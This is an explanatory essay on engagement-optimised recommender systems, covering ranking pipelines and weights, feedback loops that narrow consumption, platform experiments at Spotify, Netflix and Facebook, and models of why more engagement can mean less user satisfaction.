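# Repairing a recommender system that over-optimises engagement

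## How engagement-trained recommenders work, and what it means for one to drift

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for each person from a pool too large to browse. Social networks, video and music services, news sites and shops all use them. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) distinguish recommenders from search engines because recommenders often work without a query.

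On most large platforms that decision rests on predicted engagement. Engagement is any recorded action on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment, a share or time spent watching. It appeals to platforms in large part because they can collect it constantly and at almost no cost. It differs from satisfaction, which is how people rate an item or their time on the service when asked, and from retention, which is whether they choose to come back. Companies measure retention in daily or monthly active users or in sessions. Formal models add utility, the value people would on reflection place on what they consumed, but nobody observes utility directly. Training on engagement makes sense to the extent that engagement carries information about satisfaction, retention and utility.

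### One request on a video feed

When someone opens a video app, the app requests videos from a server. The best available model is too slow to score every video in the catalogue, so the server first narrows the pool with faster methods, then ranks the remaining videos with slower ones.

The funnel starts with retrieval. According to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, a public description updated by the company in June 2026, retrieval for Instagram's Explore page fetches up to 1,500 photos and videos, an early ranking stage passes on the top 100, and a late ranking stage puts those in order. The sizes vary by product. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* describes a lightweight model that keeps roughly 10 to 100 short videos, and its *Facebook Video AI system* gives a figure of about 1,000 for the Video tab.

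A "two-tower" model does much of the retrieval. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore Recommendations System* (2023) explains how it works. One neural network takes in only facts about the user, and another only facts about the item. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers treated as a position in space, and training moves a user's position close to those of the items that user engages with. Because the item network needs no information about the user, Meta can compute the item positions in advance, and when a request arrives the server only has to look up the ones nearest the user. However, the model cannot use the history between this user and this item, which is usually the most informative data.

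Early ranking on Explore uses the same design, but Meta trains it to predict which items the late-stage model would put near the top. So engagement shapes the list well before the last step, and improving the final formula cannot add a video that retrieval never fetched.

The late-stage model uses much more computation. For each remaining video, it estimates many responses at once. On Facebook Reels, these include how long the person will watch, whether they will like, finish, skip or hide the reel, and whether they will ask to see fewer like it. A formula combines the estimates into one score, and the server sorts the videos by it.

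The last stage applies fixed rules. X, formerly Twitter, has published an unusual amount about the ones it uses. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code that X released in August 2026, finds that a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, down to a floor of 25% for later posts. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75%. A post with few views by a little-known author may be moved up into the list. This is a form of exploration, which means showing some items whose value to the person is uncertain in order to learn what that value is. A further step penalises posts that are too similar to one another. These steps produce 50 posts, a visibility check removes some, and 35 reach the feed. Some short-video services add one more pass. *Heterogeneous Multi-treatment Uplift Modeling for Trade-off Optimization in Short-Video Recommendation*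 (2025) describes a system in which a module on the user's device reorders the chosen videos before they play.

### The ranking formula

The ranking formula, which engineers also call the value function or value model, is a weighted sum of predicted responses:

score = w₁ × P(response 1) + w₂ × P(response 2) + …

X's documentation gives the same expression. Unwelcome responses carry negative weights. Meta describes the total as "our approximation of the value that each media brings to a user".

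X's August release included the weights, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reported, though outsiders cannot confirm that the company's servers use them. Social Media Today lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, about 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a link, −43 for tapping "not interested" and −234 for a report. The following example applies three of those weights to two invented clips, one of a man building a chair and one of two neighbours shouting about parking.

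| Predicted response | Weight | Chair: probability | Chair: points | Parking: probability | Parking: points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| Not interested | −43 | 0.001 | −0.043 | 0.002 | −0.086 |
| Score | | | 0.077 | | 0.044 |

The chair clip ranks first. But in the code that Twitter published in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, while a like had the same 0.5 as now. Changing only the reply weight in the table to 13.5 gives the chair clip a score of 0.111 and the parking row 0.214. The parking row now ranks first, although the viewer, clips and model are unchanged.

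*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the probability that this particular viewer will act, not a count of what other people did, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. It also explains that rare actions need large weights to have any effect on the score. Rates vary widely between actions. *UniRec* (2026), which uses logs from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, works with seven predictions whose positive rates run from 0.2% to 38.2%.

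Some platforms have moved beyond a plain weighted sum. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, Xu and Hu, 2025) describes a learned model that combines the objectives at Kuaishou by comparing candidates with one another, and reports a 1.39% rise in time spent in the app. The platform must still choose a target for the model to learn from, and He and colleagues acknowledge that no single signal fully captures user satisfaction.

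### Retraining on the system's own logs

The late-stage model learns to make its estimates from records of what users did before. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes this cycle at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. When the server answers a request, it logs the features it used (what it knew about the user and the item) under a unique key. The user's actions arrive in a separate stream, sometimes days later. A program matches the two by key to create a training example, which records the features and whether the user clicked. Since non-responses vastly outnumber responses, the system trains on only a sample of the non-responses and corrects the predicted probabilities afterwards. The servers then use the updated parameters to make the next recommendations, and log the features for those too.

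Companies update these models often. ByteDance sends changed embeddings to its servers about every minute and the rest of the network once a day. Meta's 2023 account of Explore describes hourly retraining. More frequent updates improve accuracy, though how much depends on the setting. On a public set of ad clicks, Liu and colleagues raised AUC (the chance that the model scores a random clicked example above a random unclicked one) from 79.66% with updates every five hours to 79.80% with updates every half-hour. On one of ByteDance's live ad models, continuous training produced an AUC 14% to 18% higher than periodic training did.

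Accuracy here means how well the models predict users' actions, and the usual monitoring also measures only that. Meta's *Journey to 1000 Models* (2025) describes a health check for Instagram's models that measures calibration, the ratio of predicted to actual click rates, and how well a model separates action from inaction. A model could pass both tests while filling a feed with videos that people click and then regret. The log also holds responses only to videos that the system showed, which creates a feedback loop in which recommendations shape behaviour and that behaviour becomes the next training data. Retraining does not change the weights that engineers set in the ranking formula.

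### Four senses of "maximise"

Critics say that platforms maximise engagement, companies answer that they care about people coming back, and both can be right. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels at which a metric can serve as an objective. The paper reports on a workshop whose 18 participants included staff of seven large platforms.

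| Level | What it decides | Typical metrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company goal | What a team or the whole company aims for | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to content that breaks the rules |
| Holdout goal | Whether a team's work over 6–12 months paid off, against a holdout group | Change in views, daily active users, quality |
| Launch criterion | Whether to ship a feature after a test of 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, views, quality |
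| Ranking weight | The order of items in a single request | Predicted click, predicted quality |

A holdout group is a random set of users from whom the company withholds a change for a long time to measure its lasting effect.

Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, ranks retention as the top goal. Executives would give up a good deal of engagement for it, and teams get short-term engagement targets mainly because those are easier to measure. The substitution has some basis, since in experiments engagement-ranked feeds typically have 1% to 9% more daily active users over the long run than chronological ones. But nobody has a reliable way to find the weights that would maximise retention. That would take many large, long experiments, and estimates from ordinary logs are biased by unobserved differences between users. Teams therefore use a fortnight of clicks and watch time as a surrogate,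 an early measurement that predicts an outcome which takes weeks or months to observe. This surrogate may be weak. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, describes clicks and likes as often too noisy and sparse to show whether a recommendation supports a return visit.

Platforms make many of these short-term decisions. Instagram runs more than 1,000 models, and Meta says in a post that better tooling took it from a few model launches a week to more than ten, which is over 500 a year. In the same post, Meta gives an example of how its engineers weigh a launch: doubling the computing cost might be worthwhile for 1% more time spent on the app, but probably not for 0.05%. If each launch added 0.05% to time spent and took 0.02% off satisfaction (invented figures), a two-week test would almost certainly miss the loss, since Cunningham and colleagues report that most ranking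 changes move satisfaction surveys too little to detect reliably. Without anyone having considered the overall trade, 500 such launches would raise time spent by 28% and lower satisfaction by about a tenth.

Real launches do not compound this neatly, and many presumably just swap in a more accurate model, so the sum is an illustration of the mechanism, not an estimate. But automated tuning can push the same way. On Explore, Meta's engineers give an optimiser one goal metric and limits on how far certain other metrics may fall. Any metric without a limit can fall by any amount. Short tests can even get the sign of an effect wrong. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months.

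### Four things called drift

Engagement drift is a growing gap between the engagement a system produces and the value people get from it. Several different processes can cause this gap, and it helps to distinguish them because the repair for one can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

Machine-learning researchers call changes in people's tastes concept drift. Liu and colleagues built Monolith partly to handle it, because a user's interests can shift from one minute to the next. Fresher data corrects for this drift, but an up-to-date model can still serve people badly. A team that attributes every problem to concept drift will respond by training the model faster on the same clicks.

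The recommender also changes the behaviour it learns from. Someone who gets mostly cooking videos will mostly click on cooking videos, and the next model will train on a log in which that person seems to love cooking. Consumption diversity, or how widely one person's viewing spreads over topics, creators or styles, can shrink this way even if no weight in the formula changes. More frequent retraining might speed up this narrowing. A repair has to change what gets into the log, through exploration and through rules that put variety back into the list.

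The objective itself can also drift as weight changes and launches accumulate. The reply weight on X went from 13.5 to 5 in about three years, and the current code adds 15 to it for original posts when the viewer and the poster follow each other. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that platforms adjust such weights frequently, and that Twitter's published file had already changed once after the 2023 release. The model's predictions may be fine in such cases. Engineers can repair the formula without training anything, but they need a record of what they changed and, ideally, a holdout group to compare against.

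Finally, the proxy can stop tracking what it was meant to measure. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target. Cunningham compares engagement ranking to a market that sells apples only by their looks and ends up with attractive but bland apples. This happens partly because of how producers behave. Honest publishers choose the most clickable of their true headlines, while dishonest ones choose the most clickable headline, true or false. Falsehoods then fill the top of a click ranking even though neither the ranking weights nor readers' tastes have changed.

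Meta says, according to Social Media Today, that its recommendations reached only 48.3% alignment with users' true interests before it added survey data, and more than 70% afterwards. These figures show that its earlier signals were a poor proxy for those interests, but not that the proxy was getting worse. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports research by Ziv Epstein and co-authors, who found that X's feed learns what people hate and shows them more of it. They attribute this to optimisation for engagement.

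Reweighting fixes a broken proxy only if one of the existing predictions contains the missing information. Otherwise the platform needs a new signal, such as an item-level survey, in which it asks a random sample of viewers about one specific item they saw. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes using such feedback in ranking. The model then has to learn from the new signal. One way is partial retraining, which updates some of the parameters on new data or a new objective and keeps the rest fixed. Another is to add an adapter, a small set of trainable parameters that changes the model's output without changing its original weights.

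What users respond to immediately sometimes differs from what has lasting value. The platform can then learn the two separately and combine them, or switch between them, when it ranks. "Dual-mode objective" is a descriptive label for this arrangement, not an established term. Related work uses other names. For example, *A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking* (2026) combines short-term and long-term signals in a single video ranker and calls its goal "long-term value".

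## How recommendation narrows what people consume

The feedback loop can narrow a feed even when the model predicts well and the viewer's tastes never change. A small difference in click rates is enough, as a hypothetical example with two topics shows.

### Two topics over thirty days

Suppose a group of viewers with identical tastes clicks on 10% of the cooking videos they see and 9% of the gardening videos. On the first day the feed shows them 500 of each. After that, each topic's share of the feed equals its share of the previous day's clicks.

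Cooking gets 50 clicks on the first day and gardening gets 45, so cooking takes 50/95 of the second day's feed, or 52.6%. It then collects more clicks for two reasons: people like it slightly better, and there is more of it. The ratio of cooking to gardening grows by a factor of 10/9 every day, so after n days

cooking's share = (10/9)ⁿ / (1 + (10/9)ⁿ)

| Days of updating | Cooking's share of the feed | Overall click rate |
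| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 9.50% |
| 7 | 68% | 9.68% |
| 20 | 89% | 9.89% |
| 30 | 96% | 9.96% |

Clicks rise by about 5% over the month, and gardening almost disappears. A team that watched only the click rate would see steady improvement.

The result depends heavily on using click counts. If the system divided each topic's clicks by the number of times it showed that topic, cooking would stay at 52.6% indefinitely. The late-stage models described earlier do predict rates, but the server then sorts videos by score. If every cooking video scored slightly above every gardening video, strict sorting would give cooking the whole feed on the second day. Real scores vary between videos, so the best gardening videos still appear in the feed.

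If the system added up clicks from all previous days instead of using only yesterday's, cooking would have about 60% of the feed after 30 days. Boredom can stop the narrowing altogether. Suppose a topic's click rate falls by 0.4 percentage points for every 10 points of the feed it gains, and rises by the same amount for every 10 points it loses. Cooking then settles at 62.5% of the feed, where both topics have a click rate of 9.5%. Exploration also limits the narrowing, and if the system splits a fifth of the feed evenly whatever people click, cooking levels off at 60%.

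Chance has a large effect on the outcome for any one person. Someone who sees ten videos on each topic on the first day has about a 31% probability of clicking more often on gardening, the topic they like less, in which case the loop starts from the wrong topic.

A topic that has nearly vanished from recommendations also produces hardly any data. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes this as exposure bias. A person who did not click on an item may have disliked it or may never have seen it.

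A field experiment suggests that recommender systems narrow what people consume on real platforms. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to encourage users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the ranking scores of clips in which celebrities told viewers to sleep, for a randomly chosen group of users. That group's late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and its overall use by 2.18%, and some of the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues infer that the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect their interest in it. The campaign supplied the missing data, and later recommendations included more of that content.

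Because the experiment was randomised, it is credible that the campaign caused the rise in use. The explanation for the rise is less certain because it rests on which categories and users changed most. The experiment measured what people watched, not whether they were glad they had watched it.

### When the viewer changes too

The viewers in the cooking example had fixed tastes, but in practice people may come to like what they see often. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) defines an echo chamber as a change in a person's interest through repeated exposure and a filter bubble as a narrowing of what the system shows, and either can happen without the other.

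*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) models both together. The model, developed at Facebook, uses matrix factorisation, which gives each user and each item an embedding, or list of numbers. Multiplying a user's embedding by an item's, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives a score, s. The predicted probability that the user will like the item is σ(s), which is 50% when s is zero and approaches 100% as s grows. The system picks items at random, with probability proportional to e^(βs), so it nearly always picks top-scoring items when β is high and spreads its choices when β is low.

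The user's actual probability of liking the item differs from the prediction:

actual probability = σ(s) + γ · α · r(s), with r(s) ≈ 2.33 · s · e^(−s²)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is how easily exposure sways this user, and α is the smaller of σ(s) and 1 − σ(s), which keeps the resulting probability between 0 and 1. When γ = 0.5, an item with a score of 0.5 has a predicted 62% chance of a like, but the actual chance is 79%. For an item with a score of −0.5, the predicted chance is 38% and the actual chance is 21%. The first item gets more likes than predicted and the second gets fewer, so the system moves their scores further apart. The predictions at the new scores also differ from the user's behaviour, so the scores move again. The gap shrinks as opinions harden, falling to half a percentage point at a score of 2.

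Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this process has only one resting point if the items vary along every dimension the model uses. At that point the user's numbers are all zero, so the system predicts 50% for everything and the user's behaviour matches the prediction. From any other starting point, however close to zero, the user's numbers grow in overall size with every expected update. If the item features are also uncorrelated, every non-zero score moves further from zero without changing sign.

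So amplification does not occur if the user has no initial leaning, or if γ is zero, because the predictions are then right on average and the system has nothing to correct. Otherwise, its speed depends on the user and the ranking. In simulations with synthetic items, film ratings and song ratings, more easily swayed users drifted faster, and a higher β concentrated recommendations sooner on items like those the user had first favoured. Updating the user's numbers more slowly kept recommendations more varied. But the proof holds for any learning rate, so slower updates delay amplification and do not reverse it.

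Making a kind of content rare did not prevent narrowing either. In one simulation, the user leaned towards a category that made up between 0.1% and 1% of the catalogue. The chance of seeing that category kept rising at every level of rarity, and ordinary items that resembled it served as a bridge to it.

The model's weak point is its formula for the user, which assumes that people always like favoured items somewhat more than the system predicts, however far the prediction has already risen. Amplification follows almost directly from this assumption. The mathematics therefore explains what would happen to people who behave this way, but gives no evidence of how many people do.

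### Facebook's test on borderline videos

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They identified users for whom borderline nudity, meaning mild content that broke no rules, had made up more than 25% of recommended videos over a week. For about 37,000 of these users, the treatment group, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. A control group of the same size kept the ordinary ranking.

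Over three weeks, the treated users saw progressively less of this content than the control group, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a company post, describes this as a 2% gain in overall engagement.

The rise in interactions is hard to reconcile with the model. If repeated exposure had made these users fonder of borderline videos, cutting those videos should have reduced interactions. Users may have grown tired of the videos, which the model doesn't allow for, or the ranker may have overestimated the videos' appeal. Either way, the system had been showing heavily exposed users more borderline videos than was good even for engagement. The experiment reduced one type of content for an unusual group of people, so it does not show that adding variety raises engagement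 in general.

### What Spotify found in its listening records

In research at Spotify, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million people in July 2019 for *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*. To measure how varied each person's listening was, they needed to know how similar songs were to each other. They trained a model on more than 850 million playlists to place songs in a 40-dimensional space, where songs that often appear in the same playlists are close together.

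The generalist-specialist score, or GS-score, uses those positions. It takes the average position of everything a person played, weighted by number of plays, and then asks how closely each song points in the same direction as that average:

GS = (1 / Σwⱼ) · Σ wⱼ · cos(sⱼ, μ)

Here sⱼ is the position of song j, wⱼ is the number of times the person played it, and μ is the weighted average position. A high score means narrow listening. Someone who plays one song all month scores 1. Someone who plays two songs equally often scores 0.71 if the songs are at right angles to each other, and with ten such songs the score falls to 0.32. Unlike a count of distinct songs, the GS-score distinguishes ten Beatles tracks from ten tracks in ten genres.

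Specialists were much more likely to leave than generalists. Anderson and colleagues grouped paying users from July 2018 by how much they listened, and checked whether they were still active a year later. Among the least active users, specialists left at a rate 30 percentage points above the overall average, and generalists 5 points above it. Among highly active users, specialists were 3 points above the average and generalists 7 points below. Generalists were also more likely to subscribe. Among the most active users of the free service, extreme generalists subscribed at a rate 38 points above average, compared with 3 points for extreme specialists.

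The researchers separated "organic" plays, where the user searched for a song or chose it from a collection, from "programmed" ones. Programmed listening was narrower than organic listening for the vast majority of users. Users whose listening broadened between 2018 and 2019 had also shifted towards organic plays.

None of this shows that recommendations narrow people's taste or that narrow taste makes them cancel. Anderson and colleagues point out that someone who loves music may both explore widely and keep paying for a music service, and that people may turn to a radio station when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want something new. Breadth also seems to be partly a stable trait, since in their data a person's GS-score in one month correlated at 0.56 with their score a year later. "Programmed" includes playlists compiled by human editors, so it is only a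 rough stand-in for algorithmic recommendation.

In the paper's one randomised test, 540,000 users of the free service received songs from decade-themed playlists for a week, ranked by one of three methods. Compared with ranking by popularity, ranking by similarity to the user's past listening raised plays by 25.66% among specialists and 10.03% among generalists. The test shows a causal effect on plays but did not measure whether anyone's listening became narrower. It does suggest a commercial incentive to narrow listening, because a team that optimises for plays will gain most from giving similar music to people who already listen narrowly.

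### The podcast experiment

A second Spotify study did randomise personalisation and measure variety. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) followed 852,937 paying users in 17 countries for two weeks in 2019. None had ever streamed a podcast on Spotify. Every user had a row of ten podcast suggestions near the top of the app's home screen. The control group's row showed the most popular podcasts among people of the same age group, gender and country. For the treatment group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each user's music history and demographic details.

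Personalisation raised podcast streams by 28.90%, from a low base of about 0.077 streams per user. The gain came from new listeners, as the number of people who streamed any podcast rose by 36.33%. Those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly less.

Among people who streamed at least one podcast, individual diversity, measured by Shannon entropy, was 11.51% lower in the treatment group. Entropy is higher when listening spreads more evenly over categories. Holtz and colleagues say the difference between the groups is not a causal effect. Personalisation had drawn in many people who would otherwise have streamed no podcasts, so the listeners in the two groups were different kinds of people.

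To get closer to a causal answer, the researchers estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast with either list. Their entropy fell by 0.070, almost the same as the raw gap of 0.071. The estimate assumes that age, gender and account age capture the relevant differences between these people and those who would have streamed a podcast only with the personalised list. That assumption seems reasonable as a first approximation, but taste in podcasts surely depends on more than those three facts.

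Whether personalisation appears to increase or reduce diversity depends on which users are counted. Across all 852,937 users, average entropy was 21.16% higher with personalisation, but a person who streams nothing has an entropy of zero, so the increase mostly reflects more people listening to a podcast at all.

Personalisation gave each listener a narrower selection, but it also made listeners' selections differ more from one another. Diversity across the group, which measures how far each person's mix of categories lies from the average mix, rose by 5.96%. The most popular shows also took a smaller share of streams.

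The experiment provides little evidence about the feedback loop, because Spotify generated the suggestions from earlier data, did not update them during the two weeks, and removed the row once someone had streamed or followed a podcast. The narrowing came from the first personalised list. The differences between the groups shrank quickly once the experiment ended and sometimes vanished.

### One person's variety and everyone's

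Either individual or collective diversity can rise while the other falls. Holtz and colleagues give the example of four users who each consume a single, different item, A, B, C or D. If a recommender leads all four to consume A and B, each person's consumption becomes more varied, but the group consumes two items instead of four. Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar found roughly this pattern in an earlier field experiment on sales, which Holtz and colleagues contrast with their own experiment. Individual diversity stayed level or rose, while collective diversity fell. Researchers call this combination the diversity paradox.

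Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, argue that the paradox comes largely from comparing end points. They simulated two years of shopping from Amazon purchase records and two years of music listening from Last.fm records. They tested eight kinds of recommender, each retrained regularly on the simulated users' choices. They varied the adoption rate, the probability that a user picks from the recommended list rather than from a separate set of options, from 0 to 1.

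When Barlacchi and colleagues held the adoption rate fixed and followed users month by month, individual diversity fell at every rate. After 24 simulated months, users with higher adoption rates still generally spread their consumption more evenly, clearly so on Last.fm and only mildly on Amazon, because heavier use of recommendations had started them at a more varied level. Comparing users only at that end point would therefore make recommendations appear to broaden individual taste.

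The recommender is not responsible for all of that decline. The simulated users' consumption narrows even at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody follows a recommendation, because 40% of the options they consider on their own come from items they have already consumed. The measure of diversity is also limited. It is a Gini coefficient, which tracks how unevenly a person's consumption is spread across the items they have tried, but not how many items they have tried. A person who plays two songs equally often therefore looks as diverse as one who plays two hundred equally often. Barlacchi and colleagues note that under one algorithm the apparent gain in diversity on Last.fm came from users redistributing plays among familiar items.

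The collective results depended on the setting. With one algorithm on the Amazon data, the Gini coefficient for total purchases rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, so a few products accounted for nearly all purchases. On Last.fm the changes were small. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach ran another set of retraining simulations and also found that only some algorithms reduced diversity and favoured popular items more over time, so a platform cannot predict its own results from a simulation of a different algorithm.

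### Evidence that personalisation widens consumption

The strongest recent evidence against narrowing comes from Netflix. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of viewing choices to 35 days of data from about two million American users, then used it to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender with something simpler.

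| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in Gini coefficient | Change in concentration index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random titles | −16% | −0.7% | −2.5% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | −0.1% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +1.1% | +37.5% |

The concentration index is the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing. It would be 0.10 with ten equally popular titles and 0.01 with a hundred. By this measure, a list of the most popular titles or an untuned version of the method Netflix used a decade earlier would concentrate viewing far more than the current personalised system does. Even random suggestions would spread viewing only a little more widely than the current system, and they would greatly reduce engagement.

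These estimates come from a model, though Zielnicki and colleagues checked it against an experiment that made some titles more prominent and others less. The model's predictions of which titles viewers would switch to correlated at 0.86 with what viewers did.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. For 60 days in 2025, some subscribers had a frozen recommender while others received every improvement made in that time. The improvements raised total viewing and moved it from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, with little effect on the most obscure ones. Aridor and colleagues suggest that a recommender recommends hits when it lacks data about what else a viewer would like. Better algorithms need less data to find a match, but very obscure titles still generate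 too little.

Both Netflix papers measure variety across titles, and neither reports whether each viewer watched a wider range. The two can move in opposite directions. In the podcast experiment, listening became more varied overall while individual listeners' choices became narrower. Similarly, if Netflix moves a viewer from a global hit to a fourth Korean thriller, viewing across the catalogue becomes more varied, but that viewer's own range may shrink. The Netflix results are therefore good evidence against the claim that personalisation pushes everyone towards the same few hits, but they don't show whether it narrows what each person watches.

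There is some evidence that individuals' consumption widens too. Besides Lee and Hosanagar's experiment, Anderson and colleagues cite a panel study by Hannes Datta and co-authors in which people who took up streaming listened to more music and a greater range of it. But streaming also offers a vast catalogue at no extra cost per song, which could widen listening even if the recommendations had no effect.

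Evidence from short-video apps is mixed. *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) tracks how many content categories each user covered over seven days, relative to the median user. People who watched at least three videos a day kept pace with the median, while lighter users fell further behind. The widening gap may partly reflect how little the lighter users watched, since someone who watches two videos a day has few chances to reach a new category.

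*Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that the average number of likes on videos TikTok recommended fell the longer people used the app, which suggests a move from general hits to niche material. Users could spend a single session in a narrow "micro-bubble" and still see diverse content over a longer period. A log of one session, such as an evening of only sourdough videos, might therefore suggest more narrowing than a record of the whole month.

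## Why more engagement can mean less satisfaction

A narrow feed isn't necessarily bad, since some people want to spend an evening watching only sourdough videos. Whether people value what they watch is a separate question, and engagement can be a poor guide to it. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Cunningham and colleagues quote this remark, and many participants in their workshop had found negative correlations between predicted engagement and measures of quality.

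Researchers have modelled several ways in which more engagement can mean less satisfaction. The differences matter for repair because a signal that corrects one problem can miss another.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host can't tell whether the guest loved them or is hoping that someone will move the bowl, so refilling it out of kindness may make things worse. The platform in the paper's model also aims only to make users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour, not from greed.

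The user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and watches one item at a time. After each item the impulsive self reacts first. If the item appealed to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, knowing how the impulsive self behaves. Utility is what the reflective self gets out of the visit. It depends on three quantities:

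- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. It determines how long a session stays worthwhile.
- v/W is the average value of an item while that interest lasts (v), relative to the value of whatever else the person could be doing (W).

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, items are worth nothing to it and each one costs W in lost time, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This overrun lasts p/(1 − p) items on average. Adding the two phases gives

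average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the average utility would be negative, the user never opens the app and both quantities are zero.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5, q is 0.9 and p is 0.5. The user enjoys ten videos, gaining 0.5 from each, then watches one more and loses 1. Now suppose the platform either favours videos that end on a cliffhanger, which raises p to 0.8, or finds better videos that hold the reflective self's interest for 13 items instead of ten.

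| Content | p | q | Videos per session | Utility per session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original feed | 0.5 | 0.900 | 11 | 4.0 |
| More cliffhangers | 0.8 | 0.900 | 14 | 1.0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.923 | 14 | 5.5 |

The cliffhangers and the better videos both lengthen sessions by 27%, but the cliffhangers reduce the user's utility by three-quarters, while the better videos increase it by more than a third. A platform that records only session lengths can't distinguish between these two outcomes.

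Collecting data on more sessions would not help, because swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, not just the average. If v is 3, a user with q at 0.9 and p at 0.8 gets a utility of 16 from a session, while a user with q at 0.8 and p at 0.9 gets 1, yet their session logs would look identical. The platform needs another kind of information, such as survey answers or return visits, which in this model only the reflective self controls.

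If the platform keeps adding cliffhangers, sessions reach an average of 15 videos when p is about 0.83. At that point the user's utility is zero, and if p increases any further, the user stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when only p changes, the value that maximises session length always leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. Engagement therefore rises steadily and then collapses, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to heavy users suddenly announcing that they are deleting their accounts.

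Longer sessions can leave a user less satisfied even without an impulsive self. If p is zero, and interest lasts for 20 videos instead of 10 but each video is worth 1.2 instead of 1.5, session length doubles and utility falls from 5 to 4.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model is theoretical and simplifies a good deal. They assume that the mix of items stays the same throughout a session and that users know, on average, what a visit will be worth to them. The second assumption probably makes the model too optimistic, because someone who underestimates how much they overstay would keep coming back at a loss instead of quitting.

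People may also differ in how easily content hooks them. In *Quantifying the Engagement Trap*, Lex (2026) compared people with and without ADHD among 302 participants recruited online. Both groups found short-video recommendations relevant, but those with ADHD reported significantly more regret afterwards, more distress and more trouble keeping track of time. We would expect this if the groups had similar interests but different values of p. However, these are self-reports, and people who generally regret more of what they do would give similar answers.

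### When the tempting item wins

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model which item people choose instead of how long they stay. Each item has an enrichment value, which is what the person really wants to get out of it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate appeal. The person picks the option with the highest choice score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

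Here λ is the weight, between 0 and 1, the person gives to enrichment when choosing. The options always include something outside the platform. The following example uses invented values and a λ of 0.4.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long documentary | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Nature series | 6 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Gossip show | 3 | 9 | 6.6 |
| Outside option: scrolling another app | 2 | 6 | 4.4 |
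| Outside option: revising for an exam | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |

Suppose the person would otherwise be scrolling another app. If the service recommends only the documentary, they scroll anyway and get 2. If it recommends the nature series, they watch it and get 6. If it then adds the gossip show, they watch that instead and get 3. The service records one view with or without the gossip show, and the gossip show appears from its logs to be the favourite.

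If the person would otherwise be revising, even the nature series does harm, because it replaces an activity worth 8 with one worth 6. The service would do better to recommend something easy to ignore, or nothing.

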